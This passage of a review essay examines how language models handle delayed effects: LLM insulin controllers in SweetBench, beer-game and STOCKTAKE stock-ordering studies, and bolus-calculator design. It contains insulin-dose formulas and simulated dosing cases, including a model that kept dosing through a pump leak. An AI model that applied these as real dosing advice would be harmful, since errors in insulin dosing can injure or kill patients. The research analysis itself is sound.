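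Afrasyab's results also raise a question about Healey and colleagues' scoring, because both studies used GPT-5.5 as a judge. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-5.5 rated the models' handling of missing information acceptable in 84% of cases, while two independent clinicians did so in 52% and 70%. It also scored its own answers more favorably than the other judges did, although that difference could be due to chance after accounting for its general leniency.

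If GPT-5.5 was equally lenient about insulin warnings, the true failure rates would be higher than the published ones. To guard against this, Healey and colleagues had a person check all 100 chat answers and 100 of the others. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.94 on whether an answer was a failure and 0.74 on whether a warning was adequate. Bias towards OpenAI's products can't explain the main ranking, because ChatGPT came last.

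Given these findings, failing to ask about earlier insulin, or to mention that some may have been given, explains the models' errors much better than ignorance does. The findings provide little evidence about what a model does once it has a dose record and must use it repeatedly.

### Five models in control for three days

Li and colleagues tested that situation on the 212 three-day tasks of SweetBench. The five models had a scheduled decision every hour and reasoned at a high effort setting. They received the benchmark's lowest level of information, which leaves out meals, exercise and illness.

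Three rule-based controllers ran on the same tasks and made a dosing decision every 15 minutes. The first was OpenAPS. The second, a basal-bolus controller, used a fixed basal schedule and a bolus calculator that subtracts insulin on board. The third added rules for trends, exercise and device problems. The second and third needed a meal report to give a meal dose, so they were at a disadvantage here. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

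| Controller | Decides every | COGI | Time in 72–144 mg/dL | Low-glucose score | Variability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
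| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 79.2 |
| Basal-bolus with extra rules | 15 min | 63.6 | 38.4 | 95.0 | 74.2 |
| Basal-bolus | 15 min | 61.2 | 33.8 | 94.5 | 74.4 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS on the overall score. Its 2.3-point lead is small, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for it. But OpenAPS had four times as many scheduled decisions as the models. When it decided once an hour, as the models did, it scored 63.2, below all five of them.

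The low-glucose scores are more relevant to insulin stacking. They correspond to roughly 0.3 to 0.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or four to seven minutes a day; the usual limit is 4%. All five models had slightly fewer lows than OpenAPS, which counts insulin on board. A model that consistently behaved like the toy example's reactive half-correction controller would be unlikely to score 97. The high reasoning effort also didn't produce the overdoses that followed Luo and Zhu's reasoning prompts.

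However, the models kept glucose in the benchmark's narrow band only 41 to 55% of the time, and since they had so few lows, nearly all the remaining time was above 144 mg/dL. With GLM 5.3 Flash, glucose was above that level for more than half of the three days. When glucose runs high, a small overdose is less likely to cause a low. The models could also give sugar when glucose began to fall too far, and COGI doesn't penalize that. The scores are therefore good evidence against frequent, serious stacking, but they can't rule out occasional excess doses that a model later corrected with sugar.

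At every decision, the interface also supplied estimates of insulin on board and of carbohydrate still to be absorbed, along with the patient's prescribed settings. Luo and Zhu's models had to work out insulin on board from a list of pump rates and guess the correction factor. The simulated pump in SweetBench limited dose size and how soon one bolus could follow another. Li and colleagues themselves write that an agent that doses insulin needs dose limits, estimates of insulin on board and monitoring for low glucose.

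On average the models apparently used the insulin-on-board estimate, or at least dosed cautiously enough that ignoring it caused little harm.

### Tasks that begin with too much insulin

SweetBench's 28 tasks about the after-effects of earlier treatment include the two scenarios with stacked doses and two others. One begins with a pump still delivering a slow, extended bolus for a meal the patient has cancelled, and food arrives only later. In the other, the patient has taken sugar for a low, the sugar is still entering the blood, and the main meal is late, so a rise in glucose may not call for the usual correction.

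A reactive controller should do worst on these tasks, but Li and colleagues publish no separate scores for them. The overall averages still limit how bad the results could have been. Claude Opus 5.5 lost an average of 2.71 points on the low-glucose score across 212 tasks. If every lost point had come from these 28 tasks, its average loss on them would have been 20.5 points, equivalent to glucose below 70 mg/dL for 3.1% of the time. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the most lows of the five models, the figure would be 3.8%.

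Both are worst cases, because other groups of tasks certainly contained lows. They assume that all 212 tasks ran to completion, and an average could still obscure a few very severe episodes, since the score stops falling once glucose has been low 15% of the time. Even so, if the models had overdosed heavily on most of the stacked-dose tasks, the overall score would have been noticeably lower.

### When recorded insulin doesn't explain the glucose

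The estimate of insulin on board comes from the dose record, which can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe three episodes with Claude Opus 5.5 in which the recorded insulin didn't match the glucose readings. They chose the episodes as illustrations, so these don't show how often each behaviour occurs.

In episode E04, the patient is an adolescent girl whose infusion set (the tubing and small tube under the skin that carry insulin from a pump) starts leaking about 15 minutes into the run. From then on, only 15% of the insulin gets through. The sensor also drifts at times and reads too high. The model cannot observe either fault directly, because it has only its measurements and a dose record that counts the leaked insulin as delivered.

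Glucose stayed high. The model ordered finger-prick checks and recalibrated the sensor when its readings didn't match. But it repeatedly attributed the weak response to insulin to unreported food or a change in the girl's insulin needs. At hour 13 it replaced the infusion set, and delivery returned to 100%.

The leak came back at about hour 24 and again at about hour 48, and the model didn't replace the set either time. It kept giving insulin, including another 2.5 units at hour 50, when the sensor was showing its maximum reading. Over the three days, the model changed the set once and requested 60 boluses. The pump delivered 59 and rejected one because it came too soon after the last.

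Each decision allowed one action, so well over half of the model's decisions were boluses. Glucose was between 72 and 144 mg/dL only 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS in the same simulated conditions. The model's overall score was 47.4, and OpenAPS's was 66.2. Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL under either controller.

*Insulin infusion sets associated with adverse events* recommends that patients whose glucose is still high after two corrections inject insulin with a pen and change the whole set. The model had no pen in this task, but it could have changed the set at any decision. The rule matters because pump users usually take no long-acting insulin, and *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* warns that high glucose and then ketoacidosis can develop very quickly when a tube under the skin blocks or comes loose. COGI doesn't measure ketones, so the score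 of 47.4 may understate the danger.

The record showed a large and growing amount of active insulin. A controller that relied on it would have stopped dosing, and the girl's glucose would have risen further. The model correctly treated the recorded amount as probably too high, but it mistakenly kept responding to high readings with more insulin after it had already identified the real cause once.

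The perfect low-glucose score may also be partly due to luck. If the model's explanation had been correct and illness or stress had briefly raised the girl's insulin needs, all the doses would have reached her. The insulin still active when her needs returned to normal could then have caused a severe low. This didn't happen because most of the insulin leaked out. The two-correction rule protects the patient in both cases, because it makes them check the equipment before taking a third dose.

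Claude Opus 5.5 handled a different mismatch far better in episode C04. A 39-year-old woman skipped breakfast and lunch and exercised for long periods, and again the model received no report of this. At about hour 10.5, a finger-prick check showed 67 mg/dL, and the model gave 12 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate. Her glucose kept falling, although the record showed little active insulin. In its written reasoning, the model listed unreported exercise as a possible cause. It gave more carbohydrate and temporarily cut the basal rate, a change it could reverse later.

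Its notes then showed late-morning lows on two successive days. On the third day, at hour 58, it reduced the basal rate to 20% early and gave more carbohydrate as glucose kept falling. Ten hours later it needed to correct a high reading, and it gave only 0.7 units because an earlier correction had been followed by a strong fall. Glucose still fell faster than it had predicted, and it cut the basal rate again.

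Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.6% of this episode, compared with 6.1% under OpenAPS, and time in the target band was nearly the same. The overall scores were 85.1 and 77.7, respectively.

The 0.7-unit dose was a response to how strongly the woman had reacted to an earlier correction, so it is closer to a revision of her correction factor than to a deduction of insulin on board. Both adjustments reduce the dose, but a controller can adjust for a patient's sensitivity to insulin and still fail to subtract what remains active from a dose given an hour earlier. Better evidence that the model used the insulin-on-board figure comes from the first day, when it found too little active insulin to explain the fall in glucose and looked for another cause.

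In the third episode, F06, a nine-year-old girl received her breakfast bolus but missed the meal, then exercised while the sensor read too high. At hour 10 the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL, but a finger-prick check showed 50, and the model gave 12 grams of carbohydrate. The next morning it recalled the error, checked again and found 51 when the sensor showed about 91. On the third morning it cut the basal rate before the expected fall. Her glucose was still low 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS. On the first two mornings, the sensor readings alone would not have given a controller reason to act.

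In C04 and F06, the next day the model used what it had learned. In E04, it found the fault but failed to consider it again when the same symptoms returned. This may be because falling glucose is urgent and has an obvious safe response, while high glucose after a dose has several explanations, most of which seem to call for more insulin. Three selected episodes are too few to test that idea.

### What has to be in front of the model

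In the question study, models took earlier insulin into account when the caregiver mentioned it but often overlooked the possibility when the caregiver didn't. In SweetBench, models always had an up-to-date figure for earlier insulin, and serious overdosing was rare. So current models seem able to use information about earlier insulin when it is stated, but they can't be relied on to look for it. E04 shows that the information also has to be accurate, or the model has to check it.

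A model may also have to interpret a raw record, an intermediate case between having no dose history and being given a ready-made figure. Diabettech's *The world’s first digital endocrinologist, and why you should keep your money* offers some evidence from August 2026. Its author repeatedly ran an app's fixed prompts on 14 days of his own pump data, using eleven models. The record contained a cluster of lows just after midnight, which he attributes mainly to insulin from the evening before.

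Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached the same conclusion in all but one of their conversations and left his night-time settings alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro traced the lows to earlier insulin in 40 of 50 conversations and identified the stacking, but still raised his glucose target. This is an example of the knowing-doing gap, though a mild one, because a higher target reduces insulin. Llama 4 Maverick changed the basal rate in half of its conversations, sometimes up and sometimes down.

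The app's file put the daily insulin total at about 20 units because it left out basal insulin. The true total was closer to 36. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted the lower figure in 49 of 50 conversations, while Claude Opus 5 added the missing insulin back in all eleven answers that passed the app's check. So some models do detect when a record of earlier insulin is incomplete, at least when they review a file without time pressure. But this is one person's record, and explaining last week's lows is easier than choosing a dose while insulin is still acting.

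A model that has to estimate insulin on board from raw doses also needs to know how long insulin lasts. Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* describes an earlier test in which five models recommended a duration of four or five hours to people whose systems used nine or ten. Most of a dose acts in the first few hours, so the error is smaller than those numbers suggest, but it is in the dangerous direction, because the model treats insulin as spent while some is still working.

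In SweetBench, models that receive the estimate, the patient's settings and a pump with limits mostly don't stack insulin. A parent who types a single reading into a chatbot provides none of these. Neither of the November studies repeats the conditions of the 2025 experiment, with its raw list of doses and a decision every 15 minutes, so the good results in SweetBench don't show that newer models would avoid the overdoses that Luo and Zhu saw.

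## Stock ordering as a test of why models ignore what is on its way

A shopkeeper who waits weeks for deliveries can make the same mistake as a reactive insulin controller. The shopkeeper orders because the shelf is empty, orders again a week later because it is still empty, and has too much stock when both orders arrive. Researchers have studied this error in people since the 1980s, and several groups have now looked for it in language models. Its cause is easier to investigate in stock ordering than in insulin dosing because the amount of stock on order is an exact number that a program can show the model at every decision, while insulin on board is an estimate. If a model is shown this number and still fails to account for it, the error is not due to missing information.

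### The beer game

The standard experiment is the beer game, a management-course simulation that dates from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives a delivery, ships what the next company down the chain has ordered, and orders from the next company up, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. Orders and goods both take time to move along the chain, so a delivery commonly arrives about four weeks after the order. A unit in stock usually costs 0.5 a week, and a unit of unfilled orders costs 1.0. The players try to keep the whole chain's costs low, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer learns what customers buy.

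In the classic version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. That one increase is enough to cause large swings. The retailer's stock falls, so it orders extra beer, then orders still more during the weeks the beer takes to arrive. The wholesaler receives these inflated orders, runs short and inflates its own. Eventually the beer arrives, every company has too much, and orders collapse. The swings grow at each step up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

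In 1989 John Sterman of MIT reproduced these swings in a controlled experiment. He found that they arose because players did not fully count the supply line, which is everything they had ordered but not yet received (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*).

Orders can also swing for sensible reasons. Companies forecast from recent sales, order in batches, compete for rationed goods and buy more when prices are low. In 2006 Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed these reasons from the game by keeping prices constant, eliminating rationing and batching, and telling every player the distribution of customer demand. The bullwhip effect remained, and they attributed part of it to the same failure to count stock already on order.

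### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman described the players' orders with a simple rule. A player starts from expected demand and adds a correction for the state of the stock:

order = expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × supply line)

If the result is negative, the order is zero. Stock means goods on hand minus unfilled orders, and S′ is a constant that reflects how much the player wants to have. The number α is the fraction of a shortfall that the player tries to make up in one period, and β is the weight on the supply line. Expected demand is a running average that moves a fraction θ of the way towards the latest incoming order each period.

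Joo and colleagues report Sterman's average estimates as θ = 0.36, α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and S′ = 17. The β estimate means that the typical player counted about a third of the goods on the way.

Suppose expected demand is 4 units, with 12 in stock and 16 on order. The rule gives an order of 4 + 0.26 × (17 − 12 − 0.34 × 16), or 3.9 units, which almost equals expected demand. If the stock runs out, the order rises to 7.0, about 3 more than usual. In the next period those 3 extra units are still on order, but they reduce the new order by only 0.27 units. They would reduce it by 0.78 if the weight on units on order were 1 instead of 0.34.

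The insulin rule has the same form:

dose = share × [(glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − weight × IOB]

The share of the correction corresponds to α, insulin on board to the supply line, and basal insulin to expected demand. If β is zero, the player ignores the supply line and orders more stock to close a gap that earlier orders will already fill. Likewise, a dosing rule that gives insulin on board zero weight is the reactive policy.

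### Language models as players

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played the game in 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Newer models did much better than older ones. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the chain's total cost by 70%, and Llama 4 Maverick's costs were 82% lower than Llama 3.3 70B's. The paper is inconsistent about how older models compare with the students, giving their costs as about ten times as high in one place and about double in another.

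With no special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams, and Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, had costs 77% lower. With an improved prompt, shared data on customer demand and a limit on spending, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 80% lower. The students were probably not an unusually easy comparison, because earlier research found that experienced managers get similar results in the game.

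However, costs varied widely between identical runs. The table shows results from 30 runs of a 25-week game. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

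Orders differed between runs even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week. The retailer's orders varied little, but the differences were larger further up the chain and grew over time, because each early order changed the stock and deliveries that later decisions had to deal with.

Long and colleagues had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common order, but the variation remained, which suggests that randomness in individual answers was not the cause. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting goods on the way. They did not measure how much weight the models gave to those goods. They also found that sharing inventory and supply-line data among the players helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect, so providing more figures is not a reliable fix.

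Two other changes worked better. One was a spending cap, which limited each player's total spending to twice the total customer demand. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one section and 22% in another. In the comparison with the 22% saving, the cap also lowered the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12% and the highest cost by 45%. The cap limits the damage from a model ignoring its earlier orders, but doesn't correct that error.

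The other change was further training with reinforcement learning, which produced the last row of the table. The team ran groups of simulated games and trained the model to favor decisions that led to lower costs than comparable decisions in the same group. The best version scored each order by that player's costs from that week to the end of the game, so that the score included delayed effects. The team trained one model on all four roles. When they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain did worse than with the model before this training.

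### How much of the supply line models count

A bullwhip effect does not by itself show that a model ignores goods on order. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in all five models tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and attributed it to overestimated demand. Giving players information about their partners greatly reduced the effect. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the ratio of order variability between neighbouring companies fell from 13.8 to 4.5 at one link and from 23.1 to 10.7 at another. But the study did not estimate how much weight the models gave to goods on order, so the results don't establish whether the effect came from bad forecasts or from ignoring those goods.

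*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) used a similar four-company game. One of the comparison players was a textbook policy that orders up to a target for stock and incoming goods combined. Although this policy counts the whole supply line, its target moved with recent demand, and its orders varied almost six times as much as customer demand at the retailer and 41 times as much at the supplier.

Two studies estimated the weight directly, using the regression method described earlier for insulin. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They ran 32 games of 20 weeks for each combination of models. If a player counts everything on order, a unit in the supply line should reduce the next order as much as a unit in stock. In every combination, a unit in the supply line reduced the order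 less, and the difference was highly significant. This held even when every player could see the whole chain's stock and backlogs, although that information made orders steadier.

The reasoning models had lower costs and steadier orders than the others but still under-counted their supply lines. Putting a single reasoning model in one of the three upper positions lowered its own costs but raised the chain's costs. However, Jiang and colleagues report only significance tests, which don't show how much of its supply line a model counts, because a model that counts 90% can fail such a test as clearly as one that counts 10%.

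In November 2026, Joo and colleagues published the actual weights that four current models gave to the supply line when ordering. Their chain had a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. Each player was told the distribution of demand and saw its own stock, backlog and supply line every day. To find the share of the supply line that a model counted, the team divided the effect of a unit in the supply line on the model's order by the effect of a unit in stock. For Claude Opus 5.5 as the importer, the two effects were −0.21 and −0.25, so it counted 84%.

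Across the four companies, GPT-6.1 Terra counted 69 to 90% of the supply line, Claude Opus 5.5 counted 52 to 84%, and GPT-6.2 Sol counted 47 to 80%. Sterman's players counted 34%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse than the players, counting 27% at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler. At the retailer and the factory, it ordered more when more stock was already on its way.

The toy insulin example shows roughly how much these differences could matter. The next table uses the same patient and the controller that gives half of the remaining correction each hour, but varies the share of insulin on board that the controller subtracts.

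| Share counted | Comparable stock player | Total insulin (units) | Lowest glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ignores all earlier orders | 4.0 | 51 |
| 27% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest | 3.5 | 74 |
| 34% | Sterman's average player | 3.4 | 80 |
| 52% | Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest | 3.2 | 92 |
| 84% | Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest | 2.8 | 108 |
| 100% | Counts all earlier orders | 2.8 | 110 |

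Even a third of the full weight halves the overshoot. These figures do not predict how the same models would dose insulin, because the weight they apply and the strength of their response may both differ in another task.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows how the strength of the response can hide the fault. In normal weather its orders varied less than customer demand at every company, so by the usual test it had no bullwhip effect. It made up less than a tenth of a stock gap each day, much like the timid reactive controller in the toy example. Its chain still cost 77% more than one run by a well-tuned formula, compared with 4% more for Terra's. (All four models were cheaper than Sterman's rule.)

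The fault became clear in the main experiment, when the players were warned that a typhoon might close the port between the factory and the importer. When the port did close, Sonnet's importer ordered 2.2 extra units a day, though none of them could arrive until it reopened. Sonnet's wholesaler also ordered more, which drained the importer's stock. In one set of runs, the importer's backlog was three times as large as it was without a warning. Averaged over all the outcomes, the warning raised the Sonnet chain's costs by 169, from a normal level of about 1,050.

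A model that counted the supply line could still over-order. Opus counted far more of it than Sonnet, but after a warning that the storm was heading for the port, its chain ordered 3.3 times the extra stock given by a simple formula based on the expected shortage. The study used ten demand sequences, one prompt and a low reasoning effort, so it is a limited measure of what these models can do.

### STOCKTAKE

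These regressions show what models do with goods on order, but not what they believe about the state of the supply chain. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is designed to measure beliefs and actions separately. In this benchmark, a model manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six kinds of problem can occur, hidden from the model: demand can shift, the supplier can fail, freight prices can jump, the destination port can become congested, product quality can fall and the Suez Canal can close.

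The model receives only symptoms of these problems, such as waiting times at the port or the number of ships using the canal. Some symptoms are deliberately misleading. A supplier's reliability score is one grade too high, and a false alarm at the canal looks the same as the first week of a real closure. But the weekly report states exactly how many units are on order and when each shipment should arrive.

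Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 and takes one week, and each missed sale costs $20. The model can also lock in its freight price for some weeks, pay for an inspection or buy accurate information about the canal or the supplier. It must write down its reasons before every weekly order, which gives 26 statements of belief per game.

The program fixes the random sequence of hidden problems in advance, and the model's actions never change it. Deb and Krishnan could therefore run other policies through the same events. They chose 50 sequences: 12 with short, separate problems, 15 with long port congestion during a rise in demand, and 23 with three or more problems at once.

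The lower reference policy ignores all symptoms. Each week, it orders enough to bring stock plus all goods on order up to a fixed level of about 93 units.

The upper reference policy receives the same weekly report as the model and no hidden information. It works in four steps:

1. For each of the six problems, it updates the probability of every possible state using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.
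2. It draws about 200 possible futures from those probabilities.
3. It estimates what each action on a short list would cost in each future.
4. It takes the action with the lowest average cost.

In earlier benchmarks, the reference policy often had facts that the model never received, so a low score could mean either that the model lacked information or that it acted badly. Here both have the same observations. The one remaining difference is that the reference policy knows the exact probabilities of problems starting, continuing and ending, while the model has only a description in words.

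The skill score places a model's total cost between the two policies:

skill = (cost of lower policy − cost of model) ÷ (cost of lower policy − cost of upper policy)

A skill score of 0 means the model matched the lower policy, which ignores symptoms, and 1 means it matched the upper policy. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. In one game, costs were $9,101 for the lower policy, $6,932 for the upper policy and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5, which gives a score of 0.26. One of the 50 games has no skill score because the lower policy cost less than the upper one. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, judged which problems each written statement named. The next table gives the overall results.

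| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay (weeks) | Skill | Games cheaper than lower policy (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models named most of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began. The two with the worst scores named them slightly sooner than the others, but on average they would have saved money by ignoring every symptom and following the fixed rule.

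GPT-5.4 tended to do too little, never fixing its freight price in 87% of the games with a price jump, though it mentioned the jumps in its reasons. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did too much. In each of the nine games where its skill score was below 0, it spent more on air freight than the entire gap between its cost and the lower policy's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was responding to real problems but paying too much to do so.

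DeepSeek-V4-Pro's game was the closest parallel to insulin stacking. The model correctly recognised a two-week canal closure. It then fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew goods in and ordered another 80 units, although 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week. It still had the goods and fees after the canal reopened, and it ended the game with a skill score of −1.45.

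Claude Sonnet 5 made almost the opposite mistake in a game with eight weeks of port congestion. In week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit and more would "add to an already oversized pipeline". Those units were held up by the congestion it had itself identified. A new sea order could not have arrived before the port cleared in week 25 either, so only air freight could have restocked the shelves sooner. Air freight cost $15 a unit, less than the $20 cost of each lost sale. A controller that trusted the dose record during the infusion-set leak would have made the same mistake, because it would have counted leaked insulin as delivered.

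### Misjudging the hidden state

Two results are evidence against the idea that models ignore earlier actions because they misjudge what is on its way. If that were the reason, displaying the exact amount should remove the error, but all four models in Joo and colleagues' experiment were shown the supply line every day and still did not account for all of it. Models that judge the hidden state better should also be better controllers, but in STOCKTAKE the two worst controllers noticed problems at least as quickly as the others.

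The under-counting remained even when Joo and colleagues told their models the distribution of demand. The mistaken view of demand that Zhao and colleagues blame therefore does not explain the whole error either.

A model can know the total on order and still misjudge when it will arrive, as Claude Sonnet 5 did at the blocked port. Timing is harder to judge with insulin, because each dose acts gradually over hours. Luo and Zhu's models also had to calculate insulin on board from 16 lines of pump rates. Misjudgement may therefore explain more of the error in dosing than in stock ordering. That explanation fits the results in SweetBench, where the program supplied the figure for insulin on board and models rarely caused low glucose.

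### Knowing without doing

Another explanation is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right belief but doesn't act on it. The clearest demonstration is *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a simpler task. In these bandit problems, a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average rewards, and has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

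The team asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out a standard method for this problem, do the calculations and then choose. The method gives each button a score that combines its average reward with a bonus for being little tried. The model identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its written calculations. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

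Because the method gives one correct button, the model's failure to press it clearly counts as a gap between knowing and doing. But the Gemma 2 models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

Deb and Krishnan interpret their results as the same gap. That interpretation requires the models to have known what to do, and the evidence for that is weaker. They count a model's belief as correct if it names port congestion as a current problem, but choosing the right order also requires estimating how long the congestion will last and which shipments it will delay. The upper reference policy had the exact probabilities for this and the models did not, so some of the difference in skill may come from poorer knowledge rather than a failure to act on what they knew.

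In the blocked-port game, Claude Sonnet 5's decision to order nothing followed from its written reasons, which wrongly treated trapped goods as if they could serve this week's customers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra 80 units are a better example of the gap, because the model had correctly identified the closure and its weekly report stated the amount on order.

In the games with long port congestion, Deb and Krishnan found that the models ran out of stock in 34 to 43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem. This figure should also be read cautiously as a sign of inaction, because a shortage can result from an order placed several weeks earlier, and severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause a shortage. Across all games, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out in 34% of the troubled weeks it diagnosed correctly and 19% of those it missed. The two models with the worst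 skill scores ran out in about a quarter of their correctly diagnosed weeks, no more often than the better models, because they overspent instead.

Amar found a looser version of the gap in three small current models. The models mentioned incoming shipments in their stated reasons, which suggests they were tracking them, but they ordered in bursts. GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in more than half of its decisions. One of its retailers ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units over 12 weeks, though customers bought about 12 a week and there was no fixed cost per order to justify batching.

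This was a small pilot, and identical games could give bullwhip ratios that differed by a factor of 17. In the first round, the program also recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero. In a dosing experiment, the same mistake would record a failed call as a decision to withhold insulin.

In the 2025 dosing experiment, the small model's reasoning at 06:45 did not mention active insulin, so there is no evidence there that the model knew about the insulin but failed to account for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's review of pump data better fits this gap between knowing and doing.

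### Preferring immediate gain

A model might instead predict the delayed effect correctly but give it too little weight because it favors quick results. In the title of Schmied and colleagues' paper, "greedy" describes a player that keeps choosing the best option it has tried and explores too little. In their experiment, the largest models tried only 45% of the 20 buttons in 50 turns. Pressing a button had no delayed effects, so the experiment can't show whether a model neglects them.

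A model can choose well once it has the relevant information. When the program first made the largest model try every button, the model's results came close to those of the standard method. Reinforcement learning also made the smallest model explore more, and an added reward for untried buttons helped further.

Over-ordering in the beer game is hard to explain as a wish for immediate gain, because an order brings nothing on the day a player places it. In STOCKTAKE, an order also costs money at once, because the importer pays for shipping on dispatch and for every week in transit. A player who cared only about this week's costs would order nothing. Jiang and colleagues call their models "myopic", but they measured the low weight the models put on the supply line, which could have other causes.

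Insulin differs from stock ordering because a larger dose brings glucose down sooner, which is why the toy controller with a one-hour forecast overdosed. If current models had such a short horizon, they should overdose in SweetBench, even though the interface shows insulin on board. They mostly underdosed instead, leaving glucose above the target band, so a preference for quick results seems an unlikely cause in current models. The older Qwen2.5-7B could still have had this preference, since its reasoning improved short-term control before the lows appeared.

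The stock experiments better fit a fourth account, that models often have a roughly correct picture of the situation but no dependable rule for turning it into an amount. That would explain why they count only part of the supply line, why the share they count varies between companies run by the same model, and why STOCKTAKE found both overreaction and underreaction. It also fits the success of further training in the beer game, which gave the model practice at choosing amounts but no new information. This is still an inference from several different games, because no study has given a model the same decision with and without a ready-made rule and measured the weight it gave the supply line each time.

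### How far the analogy with insulin goes

Stock ordering and insulin dosing both involve delay, accumulation and repeated decisions, and the same equation describes an error in either task. It is therefore reasonable to use the method from stock ordering to measure how much weight a model gives to earlier insulin doses. The size of the error is much less likely to be the same in both tasks.

In a stock-ordering game, the quantity of goods in transit is known, and goods delayed at a port will still normally arrive. A player who fails to count them is ignoring a number on the screen. An insulin controller can only estimate how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, so it may account for every dose and still get that amount wrong.

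Stock ordering also differs from insulin dosing in which error is worse. In the beer game a missing unit costs twice as much as a surplus one, and in STOCKTAKE it costs $20, against $1 for a week's storage. Ordering a little too much is therefore sensible, whereas too much insulin is more dangerous than too little and can kill. A model that responds to these differences might be more careful with insulin than with beer. Surplus stock also disappears as customers buy it, whereas a person with too much active insulin needs sugar or glucagon.

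In the beer game, each company's orders become the next company's demand, so a small error at the retailer can become a large one at the factory. Dosing a single patient involves no such chain, so the wild swings in some of these games exaggerate what one controller would do alone. The regression weights are more comparable because they describe each company's own response to its stock and supply line.

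Two of the small models in Amar's game, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, were also tested in SweetBench. Both amplified swings in demand in the stock game but caused very few lows in simulated patients. They ran at high reasoning effort in the insulin task, which had dose limits and a penalty for lows, and at low reasoning effort in the stock game, which charged $1 a unit for storage. So even for the same model, poor control in one of these tasks is weak evidence of poor control in the other.

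## Ways to make a controller count earlier doses

The stock-ordering experiments showed that a model given the exact amount on order can still account for only part of it. Showing a language model the insulin on board (IOB) may therefore not be enough to stop it from stacking doses. Designers have tried stronger measures. Some use ordinary code to deduct earlier insulin from each new dose or to block doses above a limit. Others give the model a forecast of each dose's effect, train it on outcomes that include later lows, or have it share dosing with a conventional controller.

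### Subtracting insulin on board

The full bolus-calculator formula covers a meal and a high reading together:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − IOB

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams that one unit covers.

Calculators differ in which parts of the dose IOB can reduce. In the basal-bolus controller that Li and colleagues used for comparison, IOB can cancel a correction for high glucose but never reduces the meal dose. The calculator in *AIDCare*, a prototype diabetes app in which clinicians set each patient's numbers, deducts IOB from the total dose and then caps the result at a maximum.

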